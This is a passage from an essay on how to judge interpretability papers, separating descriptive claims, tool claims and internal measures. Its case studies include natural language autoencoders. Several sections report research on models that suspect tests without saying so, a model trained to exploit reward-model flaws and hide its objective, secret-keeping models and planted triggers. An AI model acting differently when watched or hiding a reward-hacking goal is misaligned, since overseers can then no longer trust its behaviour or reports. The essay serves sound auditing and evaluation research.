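The study of familiar and unfamiliar names in Gemma 2, by Ferrando and colleagues, is harder to classify. Its title and most of its experiments concern what the model represents about its own knowledge, so it looks like a description. But Nanda's team, which supervised it, came to value it mainly as evidence for a discovery method. Under the main-contribution rule, the same experiments would have to meet one standard at publication and another after the supervisors had reflected on the paper.

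Judged on its own, the description has fairly good support from the steering experiments, which changed whether the model declined to answer. Nanda's team points out that many methods can find a vector that interferes with a model saying "I don't know", so the effect alone would not be very impressive. But the search that found these directions only compared familiar with unfamiliar names, without looking for an effect on declining. The steering experiment could therefore easily have failed, which makes its success informative.

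The claim about discovery still lacks a comparison with other methods. The researchers found the directions by first sorting entities into known and unknown, so they already suspected that the model might distinguish them. Anyone with the same lists could compute the difference between the average activations for the two lists, or train a linear probe on football players and test it on films. The autoencoder contributed little to this discovery if either method would have found a direction with the same effects, but a great deal if both would have found directions that worked only for players.

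### Claims about discovery

A claim that a method finds hypotheses nobody had thought to test is a tool claim, and the method's task is discovery. Such a claim is awkward to evaluate because nobody can write a test set of things nobody has thought of, but researchers can compare people who have the method with people who do not.

Two equally skilled teams could study the same model for the same number of hours. Both could read transcripts, write prompts, train probes and group similar responses, but only one would have the autoencoder. Each team would write down its hypotheses as it worked. Other researchers would test all the hypotheses by the standard for descriptions, without knowing which team each came from. To check for novelty, the organisers could ask people who know the model, and a language model given the same transcripts, to list beforehand what they would investigate. Hypotheses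 on those lists would not count.

Suppose the autoencoder team proposes 40 hypotheses and 8 pass, while the other team proposes 20 and 7 pass. If 5 of the successes are the same, the autoencoder team found 3 that the other team missed and missed 2 that the other team found. It also produced 32 false leads, compared with the other team's 13, and each one took work to test. These figures would be poor evidence for the autoencoder method, even though its best discovery might make an excellent story in a paper.

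A single confirmed discovery does support the smaller claim that the method can lead people to something true and unexpected. This may be enough for an early paper. The comparison is necessary when researchers recommend the method over others or cite the discovery as a reason to invest more in it.

### Turning activations into text

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, make descriptive, practical and discovery claims in one Anthropic paper. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models. One, the verbaliser, receives an activation and writes a few paragraphs about it. The other, the reconstructor, receives only the text and tries to recover the activation. If h is the original activation, ĥ the reconstruction and h̄ the average activation, their score is the fraction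 of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Always guessing the average gives an FVE of 0, and perfect reconstruction gives 1. Both models first learn from summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote when asked to imagine what a language model would be thinking as it read a text. This typically gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning then rewards texts from which the reconstructor can recover the activation, whether or not those texts are true or even readable. After this step, the paper's NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8.

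When Claude Opus 4.6 reached the end of the first line of a couplet, text from one NLA suggested that it was already planning to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers edited the text to describe a mouse who likes cheese, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two results to the model's activations. When the steering was strong enough, the model stopped writing "rabbit" and most often ended the line with "mouse" or "house". The steering succeeded only about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd. The edited text also contained the word "mouse", so the steering might simply have made that word more likely.

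Another experiment avoids this problem. The system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's text and steered the model with the difference. The model then gave odd numbers more often than when steered in a random direction. The edit did not name the new answer, so the result is better evidence that the text had captured something the model used. But the behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

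The most important descriptive claim is that Opus 4.6 sometimes suspects a test without saying so. The researchers took 50 random tokens from each response and flagged the response if the NLA's text for any of those tokens described a test. They flagged 2 of 50 transcripts from ordinary coding work, both of them conversations about designing evaluations. They flagged more than 5% of responses on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned being tested. The share of flagged responses rose when the researchers steered the model towards awareness of testing and fell when they steered it away. It fell or stayed the same when they rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to be more realistic.

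These predictions suit a description, but some also fit a rival explanation. The verbaliser might infer from traces of the prompt that the text looks like a test, even if the model itself had drawn no such conclusion. More realistic prompts would reduce that effect too. The steering results show that the verbaliser can detect a direction for test awareness when somebody adds it, but not that the unsteered model suspects a test. The percentages are also hard to interpret alone. If the method wrongly flagged one token in a thousand, it would flag about 5% of transcripts, because 1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 0.05. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore use the rate to compare conditions, not to measure how strongly the model believes anything.

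The researchers report that NLA texts often contain false claims about the passage the model is reading, and that longer training did not reduce this. Broad themes are more reliable than details, and a claim that recurs across neighbouring tokens is more likely to be true. But the researchers could check accuracy only for claims about the passage, not for claims about the model's thoughts. An NLA text is therefore best treated as a hypothesis, and the researchers mostly use it that way, testing important readings with other methods.

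The paper uses an auditing experiment to test whether the texts help anyone. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 investigated a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5 that, like the model in the blinded game by Marks and colleagues, exploits flaws in reward models. The agent succeeded if it established that the model knew its odd habits exploited documented flaws. Agents that had an NLA and could chat with the model sometimes succeeded without access to the training data, which earlier tools had not reliably made possible. The NLA also raised the success rate of agents that could search all the training data. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help in any condition.

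This is the right kind of evidence for a tool, and the researchers report where it runs out. When agents could search only the pretraining documents, searching worked well and the NLA added nothing. Nor did the NLA significantly increase the number of the model's odd habits that the agents found. There are also reasons to expect less from it in a real audit:

- The researchers tested only one planted objective.
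- They trained the NLA at a layer where earlier work had already found the relevant feature. NLAs at a later layer did not mention reward models, and an auditor with an unfamiliar model would not know which layer to choose.
- They extended an earlier grading rubric to give credit for evidence from the model's internals. This seems fair, since the old rubric undervalued such evidence, but it favours tools that provide it.
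- An NLA writes about 500 tokens for every activation, so reading a whole transcript becomes impractical beyond roughly ten thousand tokens.

The claim that NLAs can detect unspoken awareness of testing is also partly a tool claim, and it lacks a task baseline. The researchers acknowledge that a linear probe, or simply asking the model afterwards whether the conversation was a test, might also work. They prefer NLAs because the model could lie when asked, or could realize only then that it had been tested. These arguments are reasonable, but they do not replace a comparison with the other methods.

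Evidence from other experiments is mixed. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026), NLAs recovered most of the secret words when applied to the difference between a secret-keeping model's activations and the original model's. But Karvonen and colleagues, three of whom had also worked on the original NLA paper, got a null result on prompt edits.

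Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, report a result that means different things for the two kinds of claim. They asked the small model Qwen3-8B to guess a blogger's age group, the period of a book and the native language of an essay's writer. For almost every wording of the question, it did better when it read NLA descriptions of its own activations than when it read the document. This supports the descriptive claim, since it suggests that the activations contain information the model cannot easily report. But Claude Opus 4.8, reading only the document, did much better than Qwen3-8B did with either input. Opus is therefore the better choice for identifying the writer's native language, and the only reason to use the NLA is to learn what Qwen3-8B has picked up about the writer.

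The paper's main example of discovery concerns an early version of Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the NLA's texts kept describing the user as a Russian speaker long before the model wrote any Russian. The researchers therefore suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an answer left in the original language, and they found such examples. The method evidently can lead to a true and useful hypothesis. It is less clear that the method was needed, because someone who read several of these transcripts might also have suspected a fault in the data, and the paper reports no comparison with a team that tried to find the fault that way.

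### Do natural language autoencoders fail both standards?

In *the pragmatic interpretability trap*, a critic uses NLAs as the main example of work that fails both as understanding and as safety. The critic argues that they fail as understanding because nobody can trace which part of an activation produced which part of the text, and as safety because the verbaliser may invent the thoughts that people want to monitor. In the essay's summary, the critic states both failures without qualification, but later writes only that NLAs "might fail at safety".

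The first charge confuses how researchers obtain a description with whether it is true. If a colleague guessed that Opus 4.6 had planned to write "rabbit", we could test the guess without knowing how the colleague's brain produced it. The same applies to a guess from a verbaliser, and the reward experiment is evidence for one such guess. The critic would be right about a paper that offered the verbaliser's text itself as proof. An NLA does reveal little about how a network computes anything. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede that it cannot currently show which algorithms a model implements or how its representations combine across layers. So the paper supports some claims about what a model represents, but hardly any about mechanisms.

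The risk identified in the second charge is real, particularly for somebody who wants to use NLAs as an automatic alarm. But NLAs could still be useful to auditors, who can check a suggestion before acting on it. The essay does not discuss the auditing experiment, which is the paper's main evidence of usefulness. That experiment is narrow, and Karvonen's null result is a good reason not to generalise from it, but a tool that helps in one kind of audit has met the standard for tools for that use, even if it does not help in another task.

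### Better scores on a method's own measure

FVE and the reconstruction error of a sparse autoencoder are internal measures, which score how well a method achieves its own training objective. A paper that reports only a better score of this kind has neither described a network nor shown that anyone can use the method.

An NLA's FVE may not reflect what people care about. If awareness of testing accounts for 0.5% of the variance in a model's activations, describing it perfectly raises the FVE by about 0.005. An NLA with an FVE of 0.75 leaves a quarter of the variance unexplained, so it could omit fifty concepts of that size.

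Šekrst and Geld (2026) make the philosophical point in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a text may contain enough information to identify an activation and still wrongly explain what the activation does. There is some evidence that this happens. According to *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Chalnev built a similar system whose texts identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but linear probes were better at classifying the same activations.

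Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, tested individual claims in the texts of a publicly released NLA for Qwen 2.5 7B. He changed one specific claim to a false alternative and measured how much the reconstruction worsened:

grounding of a claim = score with the original text − score with that claim changed

The texts scored 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but only about 2% of 1,517 specific claims made a detectable difference. The score held up when the texts were paraphrased but collapsed when their content words were hidden, so it seems to depend on the gist. The 2% is a lower bound, because the test is not very sensitive.

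He also trained small NLAs on artificial data for which he knew every true fact. In all five standard runs, the verbaliser and reconstructor developed private codes, in which the wording was false but the reconstructor could still recover the activation from it. When Dingeto used a separately trained reconstructor instead, the effect of the coded wording mostly disappeared, while the effect of true claims remained. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of such codes in Anthropic's NLAs. When they paraphrased the texts or translated them into French, the NLAs' scores fell only slightly. Private codes are therefore worth checking for, but they haven't been shown to occur in every NLA.

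The relation between the score and usefulness can also change during training. Bazzani and Mossing followed a set of evaluations over 500 training steps, and all improved greatly in the first 100. After that, reconstruction continued to improve, but the texts became worse at revealing how the model solved maths problems and when a book was written, though they kept getting better at revealing secret words for most of the training. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that longer training replaces information useful to an auditor with information useful for reconstruction. A researcher who looked only at the first 100 steps would have concluded that FVE was an excellent guide to usefulness.

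The comparison that an internal measure needs depends on what the researchers conclude from it:

| Conclusion | Comparison needed |
|---|---|
| The method reconstructs activations better | Other methods with the same budget, such as equal sparsity or equal length of text |
| Its descriptions are more accurate | Controls in which the descriptions are false, such as changed claims, and a reconstructor trained separately |
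| It is more useful | Performance on the task itself, or evidence from several methods and stages of training that a higher score goes with better performance |

For the last of these, the evidence has to cover scores as high as the new method's, because a relation that holds between an FVE of 0.3 and 0.5 may not hold between 0.7 and 0.8. Whether a method preserves the model's behaviour is a separate question. In *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026), training a module to reproduce activations transferred behaviour less effectively than training it to match the model's outputs.

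### A procedure for judging a mixed paper

1. Write each claim as a separate sentence, including those in the title and abstract. Mark it as descriptive, as a tool claim, or as a claim about an internal measure. If a sentence contains "because" or "therefore", write the connection as a claim of its own.
2. For each descriptive claim, ask for interventions, predictions and controls that match its wording. Ignore whether a simpler method would be more useful.
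3. For each tool claim, name the task, the user and the best simple alternative, and ask for the comparison. If the task is discovery, compare people with and without the method, or reduce the claim to "can lead to discoveries". Ignore whether anyone understands why the tool works.
4. Accept progress on an internal measure only as progress on that measure, unless the researchers have shown that it goes with truth or usefulness.
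5. For each connection, ask whether the tool would still work if the description were false. If it would, judge the tool by its results alone. If it would not, test the tool where the description and its strongest rival predict different results.
6. Give a verdict on each claim, then decide whether the claims that survive are important enough for the paper's purpose. Ask the researchers to withdraw or narrow the others.

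The fifth step matters most when people want to use a tool in conditions that nobody has tested. Suppose the reviewer thinks there is a 70% chance that the direction encodes recognition. If it does, the warning has a 90% chance of working in French, and if it does not, the chance is 20%. The overall chance is then

0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69

Better evidence for the description would raise this figure, up to 0.9, so the causal experiments matter to both the developer and the scientist. If the warning had an 85% chance of working in French even with a false description, the overall chance would be 0.885, and more causal experiments would hardly change it. In either case, the team could learn more by testing the warning on a few hundred French questions. When nobody can run such a test, as with a monitor for a kind of deception that no current model shows, confidence in the tool claim should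 be limited by the confidence justified in the description and in the step from the description to the tool.

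## How can descriptive framing hide a weak tool claim, and what would stop it?

To judge each claim separately, a reviewer must first find them all, and a claim of usefulness is easy to miss in a paper that looks descriptive. Suppose the team in the invented example had never compared its warning with anything. It calls the paper "Catching made-up answers from the inside" and writes in the abstract that the recognition direction "enables real-time monitoring". The experiments test only what the direction encodes. When a reviewer asks whether the warning works better than asking the model how confident it is, the team replies that the paper is basic science.

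That reply would be reasonable if the team also changed the title and abstract. If it keeps them, readers will believe the monitor works, though nobody has tested it, and reviewers may have accepted the paper partly because of the monitor. This can happen without dishonesty, since researchers often write an introduction to explain why a topic matters, and a hope can turn into a claim over several drafts.

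### Motivation or claim?

The author checklist for NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, sensibly allows researchers to mention aspirational goals as motivation if they make it clear that the paper does not attain them (NeurIPS, 2022).

One way to apply the rule is to imagine that someone ran the missing comparison and the method lost, then check which sentences could stay in the abstract. "Made-up answers are a serious problem" could stay, so it is motivation. "Our direction enables real-time monitoring" would probably have to go, so it is a claim. "Our direction could help with monitoring" could stay, but only because almost anything could help. That wording gives the reader very little information but still implies that the direction is useful.

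Three published abstracts show the difference. Ferrando and colleagues begin theirs by saying that researchers have a poor understanding of why models hallucinate, "limiting our ability to solve this problem". This is motivation, and it would still be true if the directions they found were useless for catching hallucinations. They then claim that the directions detect whether the model recognises an entity and that steering along them changes its answers, and they ran experiments on both. They do not claim to have a better hallucination detector, so they should not be required to outperform existing ones.

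Orgad and colleagues write in their abstract that interpretability "offers unique leverage" in five domains. "Unique" implies a comparison with every other approach, so this is a tool claim. They support it with arguments and examples, as is normal for a position paper, but concede that many lines of research lack decisive evidence that interpretability methods outperform the alternatives. "May offer unique leverage" would have fit that evidence better.

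In the third abstract, from *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) write that many findings "remain underutilized in safety-critical applications" because potential users cannot certify that the findings are valid. This is background to their proposal for a new reviewing system, but it is also a claim about why people do not use interpretability. Their main example is a pair of peer-reviewed papers that gave contradictory accounts of how the same small networks work. A third paper later found that each was partly right. The example shows that published explanations can conflict, but not that safety-critical users such as hospitals would adopt them if the conflicts were resolved. Hospitals might have simpler methods that work better, in which case a new reviewing system would change little.

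### Comparisons and demonstrations that flatter a method

Researchers can also run a real comparison but leave out the strongest competing method. If Wu and colleagues had left prompting out of AxBench, they could truthfully have reported that their new steering method, ReFT-r1, scored more than three times as high as ordinary autoencoder features. Because they included it, readers could see that prompting beat both.

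Comparing interpretability methods with one another is fine if the claim is only about how those methods compare. Someone who has already decided to train a sparse autoencoder wants to know which design is best. The comparison becomes misleading when researchers use it to recommend autoencoders to a developer who has not yet chosen a method.

A striking demonstration can be even more persuasive than an unfair comparison, because readers draw the conclusion themselves. Zhou, Huang and Li (2026), in *Position: Genomic Model Research Must Move Beyond Anecdotal Evaluation of Interpretability Methods*, examined this problem in models that predict whether a transcription factor, a protein that helps control genes, will bind to a stretch of DNA. Attribution methods highlight the DNA letters that supposedly mattered to the prediction. Experiments had identified the binding sites in over 88,000 sequences,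 so the researchers could check whether the methods highlighted the right place.

In one of their examples, a method called LIME highlights the true site exactly, while in another the highlighted letters lie entirely outside it. Failures were far more common than successes for most of the proteins, but a paper that printed only the first example would look convincing.

Such examples are easy to find. If a method is right about only 5% of sequences and researchers look through 100, they have an 88% chance of finding at least three good examples. Checking 100 sequences takes little work, and a reader who sees only three examples cannot tell how many sequences the researchers checked.

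Researchers who study language models face the same temptation. Sheshadri and colleagues could have reported results only for the model that was sceptical about regulating AI, where sparse autoencoders helped the auditing agent a great deal, and left out how little they helped overall.

### Offering a successful intervention as proof of an explanation

The same confusion happens in reverse when researchers show that an intervention works and conclude that their explanation of it is true. Lan and colleagues respond to the view that practical success is evidence enough, so a method "works" if the model steers well. They reply that researchers still have to define steering well and check whether their benchmark represents the situations in which people will use the method. This is a good answer about the tool, but an explanation needs a further test because steering may work for a different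 reason.

Suppose the invented team steers along its direction and the model starts to decline questions about famous people. This result might be 90% likely if the direction encodes recognition and 70% likely if it controls a general reluctance to answer. The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.7, or about 1.3, which would raise the probability of recognition from 50% to only about 56%. Even if the steering worked every time, it would be weak evidence for recognition. The team would learn more from a test where the two explanations predict different results, such as whether the model also becomes reluctant to answer arithmetic questions.

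The genomics study contains a related case, in which the success is a prediction instead of an intervention. One of the models, Nucleotide Transformer v3, correctly classified 87% of test sequences for a protein called SP1, but all five attribution methods nearly always highlighted the wrong part of the sequence instead of SP1's binding site. Zhou and colleagues suspect that the overall composition of the DNA is responsible, since SP1 binds in regions rich in the letters G and C. A model that mostly counted those letters could make useful predictions without recognising the binding site.

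This does not prove that the model relies on composition, because the attribution methods might have missed what it was doing. Masking the highlighted letters hardly changed the model's prediction for SP1. The methods could have highlighted the wrong letters, or the model could have been using a cue spread over the whole sequence. The 87% does not establish how the model works in either case.

### How common is weak evaluation?

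Complaints about evaluation began well before the current debate over pragmatic interpretability. Orgad and colleagues cite Stephen Casper, who argued in 2023 that weak evaluation was holding back practical tools. Casper complained that researchers treated their intuitions about what their results meant as conclusions. He also complained that most invented their own way of scoring a method, which let them choose whichever score made it look good.

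To avoid selecting only bad examples, he looked up every paper accepted at NeurIPS 2021 with "interpretability" in its title. There were four, and in his judgement none connected its method to anything of practical value. Four papers are too few to estimate how common this failure is. Even if they were a random sample, the result would be compatible with a true rate slightly below half.

Casper took an engineer's view and judged interpretations by how useful they were. A well-tested description with no application would have failed his test, so his count does not separate weak tool claims from honest descriptions. He also mixed the two standards in his own example. He wrote that nobody should call a neuron a "dog neuron" until they had done something useful with that interpretation, but then accepted an ablation experiment, which tests the description.

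He proposed better benchmarks as a remedy and helped build one. He and his colleagues planted hidden triggers in a network and measured how often nine interpretability methods helped people identify them in a multiple-choice test. Even with the better methods, people averaged less than 50%. This result is more useful than a well-chosen picture, which would make the methods look much more effective.

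The largest count comes from genomics. Zhou and colleagues searched for papers published between 2010 and 2025 that mentioned interpretability methods in their abstracts, and found 3,575. They had a language model extract how each paper used and checked its explanations:

- 86% used only one interpretability method.
- Nearly half relied on visual inspection, where somebody looks at the highlighted regions and judges whether they make sense.
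- 2.81%, or about 100 papers, tested an explanation with laboratory experiments.
- Most presented between one and three successful examples, typically without saying whether they had examined others.

One of the researchers checked 100 of the papers by hand and agreed with the language model 98% of the time, so the extraction seems reliable. The sample is harder to interpret because the search terms included "attention mechanism", which is an ordinary part of many networks as well as something people inspect to explain them. Some of the papers may have had little to do with explanation.

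Using only one method is a problem because the methods disagree, and a researcher who tries only one will not find out that another would have given a different result. When the researchers applied five of them to the same predictions, no pair had an average rank correlation above 0.373. The pair that agreed best on the 20 most important positions shared roughly 13 of them.

The other figure comes from the 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, where 21.8% of submissions had at least one reviewer who flagged them as insufficiently actionable. One reviewer was enough for a paper to count, so the figure may overstate how much reviewers agreed. If every paper had three reviewers who judged independently, each would have needed to flag only about 8% of papers to produce it. The workshop also asked for actionable work, so its submissions were probably more practical than the field as a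 whole.

Neither figure measures how often researchers make a tool claim without comparing the tool with a simpler method. The genomics study did not record whether each paper claimed its explanations were useful or whether it had a task baseline, and it did not cover language model research. The workshop's reviewers could have flagged a paper that described its findings honestly and made no tool claim, and passed one with a concrete proposal and a poor comparison. To measure this directly, researchers could take a random sample of interpretability papers and have one group label the claims in each abstract without seeing the results. Another group would then record which comparison, if any, supported each tool claim.

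### A table of claims

A cheap remedy is for authors to list the main claims in their title and abstract, with the type of each claim, the evidence for it and what they compared it with. This puts the procedure for judging mixed papers into the hands of the people who know the paper best. If the invented team did run its comparison, its table might look like this:

| Claim | Type | Evidence | Comparison | What the team does |
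|---|---|---|---|---|
| The direction encodes recognition | Descriptive | Swaps between celebrities with unusual names and unknown John Smiths | The prediction if the direction tracked rare spellings | Keeps it, for the model and names tested |
| The direction flags made-up answers better than chance | Tool | Catches 61 of 100 with 45 false alarms | Random flags at the same rate would catch about 5 | Keeps it |
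| It is the best way to flag them | Tool | The same 61 | A linear probe catches 72, and asking for confidence catches 66 | Removes it |
| The warning works in French | Tool | None | None | Tests it and the probe on a few hundred French questions |
| The readings help people audit models | Tool | None | None | Restates it as a hypothesis |

An author with an unsupported tool claim can run the comparison, restate the claim as a hypothesis or remove it. The best choice depends mainly on how much work the comparison takes. Asking a model for its confidence on 1,000 answers might take an afternoon, so an author has little excuse for skipping it. An auditing study with dozens of specially trained models could take months, and it would be unreasonable to demand one from a team whose main interest is how the model works.

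A team that restates its tool claim as a hypothesis has to make it specific enough that somebody could show it is false, or the restatement can also hide a weak claim. "These readings may have implications for auditing" is too vague. The team could instead write that it has not tested the readings with auditors, but expects auditors who have them to find more hidden denials than auditors who use prefilling alone. The team also has to change the title and abstract, since many readers will see nothing else.

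### What journals and conferences already require

The journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) has a rule that closely fits this remedy. According to its *Acceptance Criteria*, the most important question is whether accurate and convincing evidence supports a paper's claims. When the evidence falls short, authors can add more or reduce their claims.

The journal's second question is whether some of its readers would be interested in the findings. Reviewers should not reject work for failing to set a benchmark record, or because they consider the method insufficiently novel. The journal marks especially important papers with separate certifications, such as "Featured". A team with a good description and no tool therefore has much less reason to exaggerate, because it can say what it has without making its paper ineligible.

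The rule still depends on reviewers recognizing good evidence. TMLR asks them to say yes or no to whether the evidence supports the claims, and to explain why. A reviewer who has never trained a linear probe might see that the warning beats a random direction and answer yes. A table with a column for comparisons would make that mistake less likely, because the reviewer would see that the only comparison was with chance.

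NeurIPS's *Paper Checklist* (2026) keeps the wording about aspirational goals and asks authors whether the main claims in the abstract and introduction match what the paper contributes. The checklist is compulsory, but its stated purpose is to help authors reflect. A team that has convinced itself that its direction enables monitoring will answer yes in good faith. A single yes also covers every claim in the paper, whereas a table would require an answer for each.

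NeurIPS (2026) has also begun asking authors to choose one of five contribution types: General, Theory, Use-Inspired, Concept & Feasibility, or Negative Results. Reviewers use the same form for every paper but interpret the criteria differently for each type. Use-Inspired papers address a specific real-world need, and the guidelines for them come close to the standard for tools. Under these guidelines, new methods should be compared with both baseline machine-learning methods and any commonly used methods from outside machine learning.

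The conference has no separate paper type for descriptions of networks, so most of them will presumably go under General. This need not put them at a disadvantage, because reviewers of General papers can credit better understanding as well as better task performance, and the conference's examples of General papers include an empirical study of how well small parts of a network train on their own.

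Because authors choose one type for the whole paper, the invented team could choose General, keep its sentence about monitoring and avoid the explicit demand for baselines. Reviewers of General papers still have to check that evidence supports the claims, so they should object to the sentence, but nobody will have reminded them which comparison to look for. The rule against changing the type after submission helps, because a team that presented its work as Use-Inspired would find it hard to tell a reviewer later that the work was basic science.

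NeurIPS reviewers also have to judge significance, which includes whether researchers or practitioners are likely to use the ideas. This gives authors a reason to hint at uses. TMLR avoids the problem by not requiring significance. In 2026, NeurIPS will feature 64 TMLR papers at its main event, so a team can have a description judged on its claims alone and still present it there.

### Checking claims after publication

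Peer review ends when a journal or conference accepts a paper, but somebody may think of the right baseline a year later. Lan and colleagues propose a public platform for continuous review, where researchers could post comments, replications and small results that would not make a paper on their own. In one of their examples, a forum commenter re-examined the indirect-object circuit with causal scrubbing and recovered only a fraction of the original effect, but was unsure how to interpret the numbers. Such comments are valuable, but readers of the paper are unlikely to find them.

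The platform would also let users draw a graph of what each claim depends on, down to a particular experiment or plot. If "enables real-time monitoring" had no supporting evidence, readers could easily see that. If someone later found a mistake in a comparison the claim depended on, the system could lower the claim's score and alert its followers. A researcher who spent a day training a linear probe on the invented team's data could attach the result to that one claim and would get credit for it on a public profile.

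All this is still a plan, and Lan and colleagues acknowledge that the platform depends on active users it does not yet have. They hope that public profiles will encourage people to do work that currently brings little prestige, which is plausible but untested. Attention may also go mostly to famous papers, leaving weak claims in obscure ones uncorrected. Lan and colleagues sensibly warn that a checklist can create a false sense of rigour, and want guidelines to inform judgement instead of replacing it.

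Their sample guidelines also show how easily the standard for tools can be left out. In the main text, they ask researchers to run their methods on random models, use interventions, report negative cases and test steering on varied benchmarks, but not to compare the methods with prompting or another simple method. The guidelines that Zhou and colleagues propose for genomics include random baselines and shuffled sequences but also omit this comparison. These are good controls, but a method could pass all of them and still be less useful than existing methods. A claim table or reviewing platform therefore needs separate places for controls and task baselines.

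### How medicine assesses genetic tests

People who assess genetic tests have long separated several easily confused questions. Analytic validity is how reliably a laboratory measures its target, such as whether a patient has a certain version of a gene. Training slides published by ORISE, a US science-education institute, define clinical validity as how well a test identifies a disorder or condition. Clinical utility is whether testing changes what doctors do and improves health, and how its benefits compare with its risks.

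The slides give the example of testing CYP450 genes in patients with depression. These genes affect how quickly the body breaks down certain drugs, including some antidepressants. To be useful, the test would have to read the genes correctly and predict which patients will benefit or suffer side effects, and doctors would have to use the result to make patients healthier. If doctors gave everybody the same drug and watched for side effects anyway, even an accurate test might not improve patients' health.

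The questions carry over to the invented warning:

| | Genetic test | Recognition direction |
|---|---|---|
| Analytic validity | Do laboratories get the same, correct result? | Does the software give the same reading when somebody repeats the measurement? |
| Clinical validity | How well does the result identify the condition? | How well does a low reading identify a made-up answer? |
| Clinical utility | Are patients healthier when doctors use the test? | Do users believe fewer false answers than they would if they asked the model for its confidence? |

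Nobody would accept a good answer to one of these questions as an answer to the others. A laboratory asked about patients' health cannot reply that it reads the gene correctly. The invented team gave a similar reply when it was asked about its warning and said that the work was basic science.

But the fit is imperfect, because all three questions are about a test that somebody intends to use, and none requires knowing how a gene causes a disease. A marker that merely accompanies the disease could do well on all of them. The claim that the direction encodes recognition therefore has no exact counterpart in the table and still needs its own causal evidence. The bottom row also requires more than most tool comparisons in interpretability provide, since it measures what happens to the people who see the warning instead of how many errors the detector catches.

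A thorough assessment in medicine can also take a lot of work. The CDC, the US public health agency, funded a project called ACCE that assessed genetic tests with a framework of 44 questions. The framework covered the three questions above as well as ethical, legal and social issues, and the project applied it to five uses of genetic testing. The National Academies' *An Evidence Framework for Genetic Testing* (2017) describes ACCE as one of four commonly used methods. That much work may be worthwhile for a test that doctors give to thousands of patients, but no conference could do the same for every paper.

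### Workload and gaming

A claim table would have to be much shorter. Suppose authors may list at most five claims and a reviewer needs ten minutes to check each. That adds 50 minutes per review, or two and a half hours for a paper with three reviewers, which is a lot to ask of volunteers. The total time falls to 50 minutes if only one reviewer checks the table, and further if that reviewer just compares the table with the abstract and looks closely at the tool claims. These times are guesses, and a conference could measure them by giving the table to a random half of its reviewers.

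Software could help with the routine checking. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant* (2024) describes a NeurIPS 2024 trial of an assistant for authors completing the conference's checklist. A similar assistant could pick out every promised use in a paper and prompt the author to name the result that supports it. A person who knows the task would still need to judge whether the baseline was fair.

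Authors who want to evade the table might leave out a claim or compare their method with a carelessly written prompt. A reviewer can catch the missing claim by reading the abstract beside the table. To make the weak comparison harder, a reviewer could write down the best simple alternative before looking at the results, though an author who chose a reasonable baseline and tuned it badly might still escape notice.

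Authors might also word a tool claim as a description. "The direction separates made-up answers from correct ones" sounds like a statement about the network, but whether it is one depends on what the authors want readers to do with it. If the next sentence is about warning users, the statement should be judged as a tool claim. If the authors insist that it is only descriptive, the reviewer can accept that and ask them to delete the sentence about warnings.

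Rules about wording will achieve little while reviewers reward hints of usefulness. A reviewer who thinks "this could be useful for safety" and raises the score credits the authors with a claim they never had to defend. Reviewers could count practical usefulness towards a paper's significance only when the authors have listed it as a claim and supported it. The invented team would then gain nothing from its sentence about monitoring, and would have to decide whether to spend an afternoon testing the warning.

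## Do separate standards protect exploratory research or excuse weak work?

Under separate standards, a reviewer can accept a well-supported description that nobody knows how to use. This appeals to researchers who value open-ended exploration, since early work seldom beats existing methods at anything. Others suspect that people will call their work descriptive whenever it compares badly with existing methods.

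### Is beating other methods too demanding a test of a science?

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, seeks mathematical explanations of neural networks that computers could find and use automatically. A commenter on its plans thought that ARC was relying too much on one idea and should work more closely with the rest of interpretability. ARC replied that mechanistic interpretability had so far had very little success in beating baselines on practical tasks. It considered mechanistic interpretability largely unproven, like most approaches to alignment, including its own, and thought the field should pursue a variety of approaches.

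The commenter called this test too demanding, because it would have denied Darwin credit until somebody used his ideas to breed better crops. The commenter preferred to ask whether researchers had learned how networks work, or had made principled predictions that could have failed. One example was the finding that networks hold features in superposition, meaning that they represent more features than they have dimensions by using overlapping directions.

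The 1919 test of general relativity shows how demanding this alternative can be. The theory predicted that the sun would bend passing starlight by up to about 1.75 seconds of arc, twice the Newtonian figure. Astronomers photographed stars near the sun during that year's eclipse, and their measurements were closer to Einstein's figure. The result had no practical use at the time, but it was good evidence because the rival theory predicted a different number.

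A second commenter doubted that superposition was a finding of this kind. They argued that anyone could have guessed, without looking inside a model, that a neuron does more than one thing and that a model represents more things than it has dimensions. The surprising hypothesis was interpretability researchers' own idea that each neuron might stand for one thing, which had not held up well.

The first commenter largely agreed and defended a narrower claim instead, that features are sparse, meaning each is inactive on most inputs. Their evidence was that sparse autoencoders find directions that are easier to interpret than those from principal component analysis, an older method that finds the directions along which activations vary most. The first commenter would have expected the older method to do better.

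The sceptic replied that each autoencoder feature accounts for only a tiny part of what a model does. If researchers using either method replaced a model's activations with what their written explanations imply, they would recover roughly 0% of its training compute, meaning the model would perform about as well as one that had received almost no training. The two finally agreed that the success of sparsity was informative, though the sceptic still thought it fairly predictable.

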